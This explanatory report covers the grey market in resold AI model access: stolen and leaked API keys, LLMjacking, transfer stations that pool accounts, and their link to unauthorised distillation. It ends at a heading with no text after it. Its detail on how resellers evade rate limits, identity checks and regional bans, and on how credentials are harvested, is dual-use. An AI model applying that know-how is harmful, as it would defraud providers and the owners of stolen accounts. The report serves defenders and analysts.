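# Unauthorised resale of AI model access and its use in distillation

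## What is resold, what is copied, and how the two are connected

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their frontier models on servers they control or rent, and sell inference access, which lets customers send requests to a trained model and receive its outputs. Unauthorised resale is the sale of that access by someone the model's owner has not approved as a seller. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. The two are connected when a developer who has no permission to distil a model buys access to it from an unapproved seller. Each also happens without the other, so a provider will misjudge both if it treats them as one problem.

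### How providers sell access

Most individuals buy a subscription to an app. They pay a flat monthly fee, up to a few hundred dollars, and use a chatbot or coding tool within set limits.

Businesses and developers more often use an API (application programming interface), a channel through which their own software sends requests to the model. The provider recognises and bills each customer by an API key, a secret string that the software sends with every request. The bill depends on how many tokens (units of text, often parts of words) the request and reply contain. A request and its reply together make one exchange, the unit in which companies usually report the size of a distillation campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of over 16 million exchanges for three Chinese laboratories.

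Customers can also buy access to the same models through intermediaries. Cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex offer the models alongside other computing services. Licensed aggregators such as OpenRouter give customers one account for many companies' models. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that these aggregators charge standard rates under transparent agreements with the providers.

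A flat-rate subscription can buy far more use than the same money spent on API tokens. The provider can afford this as long as most subscribers stay well below their limits. The price difference also gives a subscriber a reason to split one account among several paying strangers.

Each route comes with terms of use. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, an API customer owns the outputs and may build products on the model for its own users, but may not resell the service or train competing models without Anthropic's express approval. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are stricter and forbid subscribers to resell the service, share a login or make an account available to anyone else. OpenAI bars its business customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys, and from arranging their use to avoid usage limits. The terms that Anthropic (2024) set for customers on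 the cloud platform Vertex had the same ban on training competitors and the same regional limits as its direct terms.

### Why access depends on country and ownership

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it supports its API. A customer who uses the service anywhere else risks suspension, as does one who offers it to others there, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

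Anthropic does not offer its models in China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer, and it also named distillation as a risk. Chinese firms had been reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so Anthropic extended the ban to any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. A Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore would therefore breach the ban even if it registered under its true name and paid the full price.

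These are company rules, and breaking them does not automatically break the law. Governments have sometimes added their own rules. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found that no single US legal regime squarely supported it. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). In November it introduced another rule, which The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported as part of a wider clampdown on Chinese developers' access to chips and tokens. Whether a sale broke US law as well as a contract can therefore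 depend on when it took place and which model it involved. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and describes resellers' sales to China as illegal.

### What distillation is, and when it is unauthorised

Suppose a shop wants to sort customer emails into refunds, late deliveries and faulty goods. It sends 20,000 old emails to a large model and asks for a label and a one-sentence reason for each. It then trains a small model on the emails and answers until the small model usually labels new emails as the large one would. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The shop needs only the emails and the teacher's answers, not the teacher's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the student costs much less to run. A rival AI company can do the same with programming tasks or long chains of reasoning,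 and end up with a general-purpose model to sell in competition with the teacher.

Distillation is not improper in itself. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Even the US government's harshest document on the subject, the joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls it "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research".

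Owners sometimes let outsiders train models on their outputs too. OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers use outputs to build models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they do not distribute those models or sell them to third parties. Customers may also use outputs to fine-tune (train further) models inside OpenAI's own service. The shop's email sorter is therefore allowed. If the shop began selling the sorter to other shops, this permission would no longer cover it, and whether it was allowed would depend on whether it competes with OpenAI's products. Anthropic's commercial terms also restrict competing development, while its consumer terms are broader and list the training of any AI model as an example of it.

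Distillation is unauthorised when someone trains a model on a teacher model's outputs even though the terms attached to those outputs forbid it and the owner has not approved an exception. Companies and US agencies also call this a "distillation attack", or "illicit" or "malicious" distillation. It often involves false names, huge volumes of requests and a laboratory in an unsupported country. These signs help to reveal the practice but are not part of its definition. A company that registers honestly and pays in full is still distilling without authorisation if it uses the outputs to train a competing model that the terms forbid. Someone who uses a stolen key to write essays commits a different wrong, because they are not training a model on the outputs.

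The definition is hardest to apply when the trainer never dealt with the teacher model's owner. A laboratory that buys a file of saved exchanges from a reseller may not have accepted any terms, in which case the owner would have to rely on law other than contract to act against it. The account holder's breach is clearer, because Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid customers from supporting a third party's attempt to train a competing model.

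### Four kinds of access that reports run together

The accounts behind cheap access to AI models differ in who opened them, who pays for them and who can shut them down, but news coverage tends to give all such access the same label, usually "stolen".

| Kind of access | Who holds the account | Has the provider approved the resale? | Who usually bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed resale | An approved platform or aggregator | Yes | The end customer |
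| Shared or pooled subscription | A real subscriber who paid | No | The provider, if the group uses more than the fee covers |
| Account opened by fraud | Someone using false details, or a card that is not theirs | No | The provider, the cardholder or the bank |
| Stolen credentials | A genuine customer who does not know | No | That customer |

The differences matter because they call for different remedies. A customer whose key was stolen needs a new key and perhaps a refund, and closing the account would punish the victim. Closing an account is the right response when it was opened by fraud. A subscriber who shares a login with a housemate has broken the same clause as one who rents it to twenty strangers, though few providers would want to treat the two alike.

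Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* blurs different kinds of supply by summarising Qian's investigation under a headline about "stolen credentials". Qian described several sources, including free trial credits, unused quota, misused discounts and subscriptions split among users. Qian also mentioned accounts bought with stolen or fraudulent cards, whose share was difficult to verify. An account bought with a stolen card should be classed as fraud, because no existing customer of the provider has lost a key and a search for leaked keys would not find the account.

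The unauthorised kinds of resale look identical to the buyer. A transfer station, or relay, is a proxy service that forwards customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, and it may use all of these kinds at once. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that can be applied from outside, counting a service as a "shadow API" if it gives indirect access to proprietary models in restricted regions, sells that access on its own credentials or credits, and does not publicly document its route to the provider. Azure and OpenRouter fall outside the definition because their routes are public. The test separates documented sellers from undocumented ones, but it cannot show whether an undocumented seller's accounts are shared, fraudulent or stolen.

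Some cases fit more than one category, such as when an employee sells spare quota from an employer's account. The account is genuine, the employer pays, and the employee had permission to use the key but not to sell its use. If the employer did not know, the case is closest to stolen credentials, with an insider as the thief. If a manager approved the sale, it is unauthorised resale by the customer itself. In both cases, Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, so the employer is responsible for the breach even where it is also the victim. A sensible provider would ask what the employer knew before deciding whether to issue a new key or close the account.

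When a licensed aggregator serves an unidentified customer, the resale is authorised, but the customer may be in an unsupported country or may be training a competitor. The joint advisory lists third-party aggregators that automatically obscure user metadata among the pathways for distillation. An aggregator's licence to sell access does not determine whether a particular customer may buy it or what that customer may do with the outputs. A provider that cannot identify the aggregator's customers depends on the aggregator's own checks.

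Anthropic lets API customers use its model to power products for their own users but forbids them to resell the service, and its terms do not clearly separate the two. A tax assistant built on the model is clearly a product, and a relay that passes every request through unchanged is clearly resale, but a thin chat app that adds a logo and a few saved prompts could be either.

### What resale gives a distiller

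Industrial-scale distillation takes more exchanges than one account normally allows, because providers set rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens an account may use in a given period. A reseller with thousands of accounts can spread the traffic across them, and may charge as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Qian. It also hides the buyer, because the provider sees the relay's network address instead of the customer's. Distillation traffic can also be hidden among other requests, and Anthropic found one proxy network mixing it with requests from unrelated customers.

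Resellers may also contribute to distillation indirectly, by selling records of their customers' use. Every prompt and reply passes through the operator's server, where the operator can keep a copy. Chinese developers have said that operators sell these logs as training data, but Qian treats systematic sale as unverified. If it happens, ordinary users unknowingly produce the training data, and the laboratory that buys the logs doesn't have to query the model itself.

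Most customers of these services appear to be ordinary users. Zhang and colleagues began with 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences whose code called language-model APIs, and found that 21 used at least one shadow API. They then traced those services through other public code and identified 17 services used in 187 papers. They attribute this use to price, payment barriers and regional restrictions, and decline to treat use alone as misconduct. Their search covered research code, so it could find only researchers. Qian, drawing on informal conversations and desk research, describes a wider group of students, hobbyists, individual developers and companies. Neither source measures traffic, and a single laboratory sending millions of exchanges could account for more of it than thousands of students.

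Qian criticises both the White House and Anthropic for treating proxies as something a few laboratories designed for extraction, and for overlooking the much larger market behind them. This is a fair warning against assuming that every relay serves a distillation campaign, but it only partly applies to Anthropic's disclosure, which described commercial services that resell access and carry other customers' traffic.

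Distillers can also get access without a reseller. The joint advisory describes Chinese AI companies using not only transfer stations but also providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers. Mahmood told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers create fraudulent accounts themselves (*Written Testimony*). Anthropic traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, who may have created them or bought access from someone else. Evidence of the copying comes from Chinese documents as well as American accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of US models' output to train domestic rivals (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

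Shutting down every transfer station would not end distillation, but it would make it more expensive and easier to detect. It would also cut off many people who were only using the stations to write code. An account's presence in a reseller's pool is good evidence that access is being resold, but only weak evidence of anything more, including distillation.

Anyone who has to protect a model, or judge whether a provider protects it, does best to start by learning how keys leak from companies and how transfer stations pool accounts. With that background, an investigator can tell a distillation campaign from ordinary resale traffic and try to establish who ran it. The next step is to learn how the collected outputs are used in training and how much capability the student model gained, because the size of the loss affects how much inconvenience honest customers should accept. A provider can defend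 its model by verifying customers, limiting use, closing accounts and reducing what a student model can learn from its outputs. When these controls are not enough, it has to turn to the law, government and intelligence shared with other companies.

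## Tracing stolen keys and enterprise credentials to the resale market

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials or exposed systems to run AI models at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig coined the name in May 2024, after cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The first intruders stole cloud credentials, checked which models the account could reach and tried to run them. Less than two years later, Sysdig's *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) described an underground market where buyers need no technical skill.

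A typical theft has four stages: a key leaks or a company leaves a server open, someone checks what access it gives, someone sells that access, and the owner receives the bill. Different people may handle each stage, so whoever finds a key may never use it. The evidence is fairly good on leaks, checking and bills, but weaker on sales, because few outsiders can see which account a reseller's traffic runs through. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, which have measured quite different things.

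### How credentials get out

The simplest leaks happen when a developer publishes an app or code sample containing an API key and automated tools find it. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein (2026), who writes for the security company Intezer, searched files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and extracted 647 different keys for AI services. About 62% were for Google's Gemini, and most of the files were Android apps. Only three of the keys still worked, all from recent uploads. Fishbein infers that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them. Many of the files were also old, so the result is weak evidence about whether a key would still work in its first few hours in public.

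Malware is harder for a provider to police. Infostealers are malware that copies passwords, keys and browser data from an infected computer. They can also take session tokens, the strings that keep a user logged in. A thief who loads one into another browser may get into the account without a password or a second login check. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyses a batch of infostealer data that a vendor gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The batch covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

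Okta, which sells identity and login services, found Google tokens on 4,144 of the machines. Its conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens depends on counting every Google login, though the same token also opens a person's email and documents. Anthropic's tokens are a cleaner measure. Okta found 561 of them on 404 machines, about 7% of the total, and 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. It also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them OpenAI's. An unexpired token may still fail if the user has logged out or the provider has ended the session. Okta's firmest finding is 24 API keys that still worked, for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. These figures come from one batch of data that criminals gave away, and the fresher data they sell could be better or worse.

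Outsiders can use a company's access to AI models without stealing its keys. Fishbein and a colleague at another firm scanned about 4,500 servers running AI software that companies host themselves, and found unprotected servers for every program they examined. Many ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, so an intruder gained computing time but no access to a frontier model. Others were gateways that held the owner's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and passed requests on to those companies. Anyone who can reach an unprotected gateway can send requests at the owner's expense without seeing the keys, so a search for leaked keys would not reveal the problem.

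### From checking to selling

Anyone pricing a stolen credential must first find out what it gives access to. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026), a study for the monitoring company Datadog, examines this stage for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from Anthropic and others. One credential-harvesting platform treated Bedrock access as a separate item to check, copy and export. McCloskey had only the code of the platform's web interface, so could infer its purpose but not how much anyone used it. Two unrelated scripts tested lists of Amazon credentials for model access in several regions. According to a summary of the research by O RLY CYBER (2026), a security news account, some tools also look up a stolen account's remaining credit and search specifically for Claude models.

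These checks cost almost nothing, so an alert based on spending will miss them, but they leave entries in the customer's logs. McCloskey advises defenders to watch both Bedrock calls that run a model, Converse and InvokeModel, because tools differ in which one they use.

Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has made the most detailed attempt to link the checking to a marketplace. For the company's report *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 on honeypots, decoy servers that imitated badly secured AI systems. They found that tests from infrastructure tied to one online marketplace came, on average, two to eight hours after public scanning. The marketplace advertised discounted access to more than 30 model providers. Shared infrastructure and an alias on an administration page led them to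 a single operator.

In their full report, Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to several actors over 40 days, so the count covers more than that operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases. Each session was also only an attempt against a decoy, so the count measures how often people tried to gain access, not how many companies lost anything. The timing and shared infrastructure are decent evidence that a seller was looking for open servers, but they don't show how much of the access it sold was stolen.

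*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes one service, which sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, runs on stolen keys. Okta found vendors openly advertising session tokens for AI services.

### What victims have paid

Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a thief could cost a victim up to about $46,000 a day. ClawBeat's *LLMjacking can run up your business’ AI bill fast* (2026), a machine-written summary of a ZDNet article, attributes to Sysdig a newer estimate that the cost could be more than $100,000 a day.

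Bills from incidents have since reached the same range. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. According to David's summary, some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals reached up to $1 million before anyone cut off access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes $100,000 bills building up "in minutes". At either rate, a company that waits for its monthly invoice will discover the misuse much too late to prevent large losses.

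Okta lists three more cases: nearly $1 million for one organisation, $600,000 in AI credits for a testing organisation whose API key was stolen, and $25,000 for a software architect. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, dates the architect's bill to April. None of these figures shows a typical loss, because companies call incident responders about large bills, and a theft of $30 a day from a busy account may never be reported.

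### Why a business account is worth more than a new one

A thief who opened a new account would soon reach its usage limits. Fishbein's survey of free plans includes one that allows 20 requests a day and another that allows 1,000 calls a month. Paid API accounts also commonly start with low limits, which rise as the customer pays its bills. A company that has used a model for two years already has high limits and a working payment method, and a sudden rise in its traffic may look like a successful product launch.

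The account may also carry privileges that no new customer would get. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), customers had to meet eligibility criteria to use Azure OpenAI, the company's cloud service for OpenAI's models. Microsoft gave some trusted customers full control of the content filters and let some turn off abuse monitoring, in which case it stored none of their prompts or outputs. Someone using such a customer's key could benefit from the same settings. Microsoft also usually emailed a customer about confirmed abuse and allowed time to explain before suspending the account, which gave a thief more time to use it.

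The owner of a stolen account can cancel its key at any moment, so a reseller who depends on stolen keys needs a steady supply. Morin reports that attackers put several compromised accounts behind a single proxy, which also hides the keys from buyers.

### The Storm-2139 case

The fullest public record of stolen AI access being resold comes from a Microsoft lawsuit. In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited images, and its investigators found that the keys had been stolen. It sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

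Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group it calls Storm-2139 into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them at various prices, and users. A relay added stolen keys to the users' requests and forwarded the requests to Azure. Much of the output was sexual imagery, including fake images of celebrities. As far as Microsoft could tell, three of the users it sued had not made anything that broke its content rules.

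The company's two accounts differ on how the keys were lost. The public announcement attributes them to credentials scraped from public sources. The complaint leaves the precise method unknown but alleges systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. A victim in this case that found no key in its own code could not safely have concluded from that alone that the code was clean.

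Microsoft won control of the infrastructure, but there is little sign of what happened to the people behind it. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running list that reaches June 2026, credits the court order with cutting off the group's revenue. It reports arrests or prison sentences in two other operations but none in this one, although Microsoft had said in 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records the seizure but no final judgment. The complaint's detailed account of the scheme therefore remains a set of allegations.

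### What the account holder should do

The first step after a key leaks is to cancel it. Deleting it from the code is not enough, because copies remain in old versions and in other people's downloads. Companies can run secret-scanning tools over their code before publication and regularly afterwards. They should also scan the configuration files on developers' machines, because infostealers search those files.

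Having fewer permanent keys to steal is better still. Microsoft advises customers to move live services from API keys to its identity system, with access based on each user's role, or to replace keys regularly. Okta recommends short-lived credentials that software renews with a second, better protected token. A stolen credential then works for less time, but malware that also steals the renewal token can defeat this protection. A newer technique ties a browser session to one device, so a copied token fails elsewhere. Chrome 145 for Windows supports it, but each website must support it too.

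A key's permissions matter as much as its lifetime. The security firm FortiGuard Labs investigated a case in which an intruder used a long-lived Amazon key with full administrator rights to run paid models on Bedrock (三村, 2026, *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」*). A key for a customer-service chatbot should be able to run only the model the chatbot uses. Otherwise a thief may enable more expensive models or remove the spending limit.

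A company whose software runs on its own servers can also restrict the key to those servers' network addresses, a control known as IP allowlisting, so that a stolen key doesn't work from anywhere else. Allowlisting doesn't help if the company has left a gateway open, because requests sent through the gateway come from an allowed address. The gateway needs its own login, which Cohen and Fogel expect to stop opportunistic attackers.

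Caps and alerts limit the damage when all of this fails. Suppose a company spends $400 by 6 p.m. every weekday and nothing at night or at weekends. A thief starts using its key at 6 p.m. on a Friday and spends $100,000 a day, or about $4,167 an hour. Without controls, nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. A cap stops all spending at $2,000 per calendar day. An alert goes to the on-call engineer when the key is first used in a new region, and the engineer cancels the key an hour after the theft began.

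| Controls in place | Stolen use by Monday, 9 a.m. |
|---|---|
| None | About $262,500 |
| Daily cap only | $7,600 |
| Alert only | About $4,167 |
| Cap and alert | $1,600 |

With only the cap, the thief spends the remaining $1,600 in about 23 minutes on Friday, then $2,000 on each of the next three days. The cap limits the loss until someone responds to the alert and ends the theft.

In practice, many cloud budget tools only send a notice and let the spending continue, so the customer has to check that its "limit" stops requests. Usage records can also arrive late, and a one-hour delay would let this thief spend roughly another $4,167 before the cap took effect. Once reached, a cap also blocks the company's own software. If the test system and the customer-facing product use separate keys with separate caps, a theft from the test system won't take down the product.

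The alert in the example was triggered by use in a new region, not by spending. An alert for the first use of an unfamiliar model would work the same way, and either might catch the cheap checks that come before the expensive use. Morin adds that the security team, as well as finance, should be told about an unexpected rise in AI costs. But a thief who uses the normal model in the normal region and stays below the cap could go unnoticed for a long time.

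### Whether stolen keys feed distillation

Little evidence links stolen credentials to distillation. Anthropic's September 2026 report on distillation mentions illegally obtained API keys, which is a good reason to believe that some distillers have used them. None of the studies of victims described above measures how much distillation traffic used stolen credentials or documents a distillation campaign that used them.

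Okta counted credentials that someone might use later, Pillar recorded people testing decoys, and the Storm-2139 complaint concerns images. None of the three was about distillation. The complaint alleges that the group's relay logged prompts and saved the images that came back, so a relay running on stolen keys can keep the kind of record that a distiller might buy. But it does not allege that anyone sold those records or trained a model on them. TechRadar's summary of Google's findings lists proxy services among the uses of stolen access, and distillers could be among the customers of those services.

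Stolen keys may not carry most of the traffic. A large campaign needs dependable access for weeks, and the more a distiller uses a stolen key, the sooner its owner will notice the charges. Subscriptions bought in bulk and accounts opened with false details have no other owner who would notice. However, a campaign spread over thousands of accounts could include some stolen ones, and a laboratory that buys from a reseller may not know or care which accounts are stolen.

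Providers could measure the overlap by comparing the accounts in known campaigns with customers' reports of theft. Victims can help by saving their own logs and telling the provider which key was stolen and when the unusual traffic began. They should do this quickly because, according to the complaint, Azure OpenAI kept prompts and outputs for at most 30 days. A victim who first learns of the theft from a monthly invoice may find that records of the earliest requests have already been deleted.

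## How transfer stations pool accounts and resell access

Stolen keys are an unreliable source of access for transfer stations. Most of the supply that investigators have described comes from accounts that sellers open, buy or rent. Providers keep closing these accounts, so an operator runs many of them as an account pool, which customers reach through one service with one key. The operator spreads requests across the pool and replaces the accounts it loses.

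### Where the accounts come from

Free credit is a seller's cheapest source of access. Anthropic gives new API customers $5, and Qian lists registering accounts in bulk to collect this credit among the stations' tactics. Amazon offers $100 of credit to new Bedrock accounts, and Okta found a service whose advertisements attributed its low prices to bonuses such as this one. Kirk reports that a configuration error by the operators revealed that the service had nearly 900 active users.

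Startup programmes offer far more credit per account, up to $350,000 from Google for AI startups and up to $100,000 from Anthropic, though a fake startup may get much less. Kirk describes sellers who use bots to register fake accounts and pool the credits.

Real startups also sell credits they don't need. In *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, written for the company Vectoral, Lenhard (2026) found a marketplace listing such credits at 30–80% off. One broker offered Lenhard an account that could spend $100,000 a day. Lenhard doesn't describe a completed purchase, so the figure is only the broker's claim. The broker supplied an address for requests instead of the API keys, so the buyer would in effect have been using a transfer station.

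Other sellers pay for subscriptions and divide them. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on the trade's profits first published by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, describes people who buy memberships in bulk and assign 20 users to each. It also describes employees of large companies who get very cheap or unlimited model use at work, connect their own API keys to a private station and recruit agents to sell the access. Qian also lists misused corporate and education discounts. The provider gets paid in most of these cases, so a search for stolen cards would miss them.

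Some sellers never intend to pay. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes accounts that run on stolen cards, and others whose owners use the service and then ask the bank to reverse the charge. Sellers also use prepaid cards with a fixed limit, so the provider presumably cannot collect anything above it. The provider may not learn of the loss until it has supplied the tokens.

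Free consumer products are another source of access. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbots and coding tools into APIs. The projects, 93% of which dated from 2026, drew on 64 services. The study traced 1,588 separate routes to a model and found code for choosing or rotating accounts on 304 of them. These are counts of code, so they do not show how many people use the projects or whether anyone charges for them.

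Companies that don't sell model access can also be abused this way. Hou and colleagues mention a project that turned a restaurant chain's customer-support chatbot into a back end for coding tools. The chain, or whoever supplies its chatbot, would pay for the tokens.

### One request, from the customer to the model and back

A developer in Chengdu who wants Claude to find a bug might pay a transfer station for a key and set a coding tool to send requests to the station's address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), such an intermediary checks the customer's key, picks an account from its pool, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. The provider sees a valid credential, runs the model and charges the pooled account. The station passes the reply back and records how many tokens the customer used.

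Encryption protects both connections, but the station has to decrypt the request before forwarding it. The station therefore has the whole exchange in readable form, including any code or files the tool sent.

| Stage | What the provider sees | What the provider cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The customer pays the station | Nothing | The customer's name, the price and the payment method |
| The customer sends a request | Nothing | The customer's network address and location |
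| The station picks an account | Nothing at that moment | The rest of the pool |
| The station forwards the request | The account, its credential, the proxy's network address and the prompt as it arrives | How many people share the account, and whether the station changed the prompt |
| The model replies | The reply, the token count and the charge | Whether the station stores the reply |
| The station returns the reply | Nothing | What the customer receives and pays |

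The prompt may still reveal who the customer is. File names, code comments and working hours can suggest a place or an employer, though a provider would have to look for these clues.

Pooling also multiplies rate limits. If each account may send 100 requests an hour, a pool of 500 accounts can send 50,000 an hour without any account exceeding its limit.

Frequent switching between accounts raises the customer's costs. Providers charge less for context they have recently processed for the same account, such as the earlier part of a long coding session. Qian notes that when a station moves the session to another account, this discount is lost and the customer pays full price for the same text again. The move may also leave a trace, because a long conversation suddenly appears on an account where it did not begin.

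If a station sends a customer's request to a different company's model, the advertised provider never receives it. If that provider were Anthropic, it could not count the customer from its own traffic, however good its detection was.

Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services they identified ran on One API, an open-source gateway, or on software derived from it. Lenhard found the same software behind almost every relay examined, but notes that many companies use it legitimately to share their own accounts among staff. Its presence on a server is therefore weak evidence of unauthorised resale.

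### Who does what

Few people in the trade handle every stage. Qian describes account merchants who register or acquire accounts in bulk, and separate suppliers of phone numbers, payment cards and the means to pass identity checks. Lenhard places account-pool operators between these suppliers and the stations. The operators keep the accounts working and offer them through a single API, and the stations add a Chinese-language website, billing and customer support.

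Some retail sellers buy access wholesale from the station and resell it on shopping sites such as Taobao. Others work as agents for the station and usually keep 20–40% as commission, according to Wallstreetcn. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes packages priced by account, by token or by request. A package priced by request doesn't limit tokens, so it suits customers with very long prompts.

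This division of labour makes the market hard to close down. If a provider bans one station's accounts, the merchants can supply more, and Qian says that a new proxy can be running within hours. If a station closes, its pool can serve another. Lenhard adds that many operators run both the pool and the station, so losing one may damage the other. A provider that traces several stations to one pool can do more damage by closing the whole pool than by banning accounts as each station exposes them.

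Nobody has a good count of the sellers. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported in October 2026 that, according to one occupant of a Beijing office building, six of its about 30 tenants sold access to Claude. The building is in Haidian, a district full of universities and technology companies, so it may be far from typical.

IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) puts the national total in the tens of thousands. It also describes shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States that sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon. IANS was summarising a South Korean newspaper, which cited The Information, so neither claim should carry much weight without the original evidence. Shell companies would make commercial sense, though, because they could give a reseller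 higher limits and an account that looks like any other business customer's.

The trade is easy to enter, which has pushed down profits. Wallstreetcn reports that one person can set up a station with existing software, and that operators who buy access through proper channels now make a margin of about 30%. Some operators give up within a week, while others earn more by charging beginners for lessons in running a station.

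Most customers can pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that 40 of the 100 proxy services it surveyed also took cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The security company Fortra describes customers paying in cryptocurrency for access at 5–15% of the official price.

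Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, also found that payments from wallets it suspects are Chinese rose in the days after new US models came out. It says it cannot confirm the cause from its data. Distillers might have been rushing to copy the new models, or programmers might equally have wanted to try them. Investigators can use public cryptocurrency records to link a station to its suppliers if they can identify the wallets. These records don't cover the 60 services in the survey that did not take cryptocurrency.

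### How access can cost so little

Lenhard gives the example of a package with $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At 7 yuan to the dollar, the buyer pays about $61, a discount of about 98%.

Lenhard's conversion, "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", is wrong. Dividing 425 by 3,333 gives 0.13, but that is the price in yuan of each dollar of credit. A dollar spent on this package buys about $55 of credit. The corrected figure fits better with the rest of Lenhard's data, in which the ten cheapest relays had median discounts of 94–98%. Qian reports a higher usual price of 1 yuan per dollar of credit, or about 14 cents, a discount of 86%.

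Subscriptions can explain many of these prices. Wallstreetcn gives the example of a seller who buys 100 Claude Max accounts, splits each among 20 people and charges each person $50 a month. The seller takes in $100,000 a month. At Qian's figure of $200 a month for a Max plan, the accounts cost $20,000, leaving $80,000 before other expenses.

Whether the customers save money depends on how much use each plan allows. Suppose a $200 plan allows use that would cost $4,000 through the API. Each of the 20 customers can then get $200 of use for $50, a 75% discount. The seller could charge each customer as little as $10, a 95% discount, and still recover the plan's fee. The lowest price that covers the plan, as a share of the API price, is the plan's fee divided by the API value of all the use its customers can get.

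| Price per $1 of official credit | Discount | Use that a $200 plan must yield each month to break even | Supply that could explain the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 40% | About $330 | Startups' unused credits or a shared plan |
| 14 cents | 86% | $1,400 | A heavily used shared plan |
| 5 cents | 95% | $4,000 | A shared plan with very generous limits, or free credits |
| 1.8 cents | 98.2% | About $11,000 | Free credits, unpaid bills or a cheaper model |

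A provider, unlike an outsider, knows its own limits, so it can replace the estimates in the third column with real figures and see which prices a shared plan could support.

Bulk buying explains only modest discounts, though sellers often cite it as the reason for their prices. Wallstreetcn reports that resellers with corporate discounts pay about 70% of the official price. Lenhard, who has worked on an AI gateway, considers even a 40% discount very unlikely for anyone but a provider's largest customers.

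At the other extreme, Wallstreetcn found a station that charged 0.18 yuan per dollar of credit and sold 100 million tokens for 36 yuan, which implies an official price of about $200. The station's supplier charged 10 yuan, or about $1.43, for the same tokens. To break even at that price, a supplier sharing a $200 monthly plan would need to get about $28,000 of use from it each month. The low price is much more likely to come from free credits, fraud or a substituted model.

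A very low advertised price still does not prove fraud. Stations multiply the official price of each request by a figure they choose before deducting it from the customer's balance. With a multiplier of three, a dollar of use bought with the 1.8-cent credit really costs about 5.5 cents. Customers may also leave much of their credit unused. If buyers of the $3,333 package used only a quarter of it on average, the seller would receive about 7 cents for each dollar of use it had to supply. A new station may also sell at a loss to attract customers. Wallstreetcn describes one whose founder said it spent at least 100,000 yuan a day on subsidies.

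Once these explanations are ruled out, either someone else must be paying for most of the buyer's use or the buyer is not getting the advertised model.

### What the buyer receives

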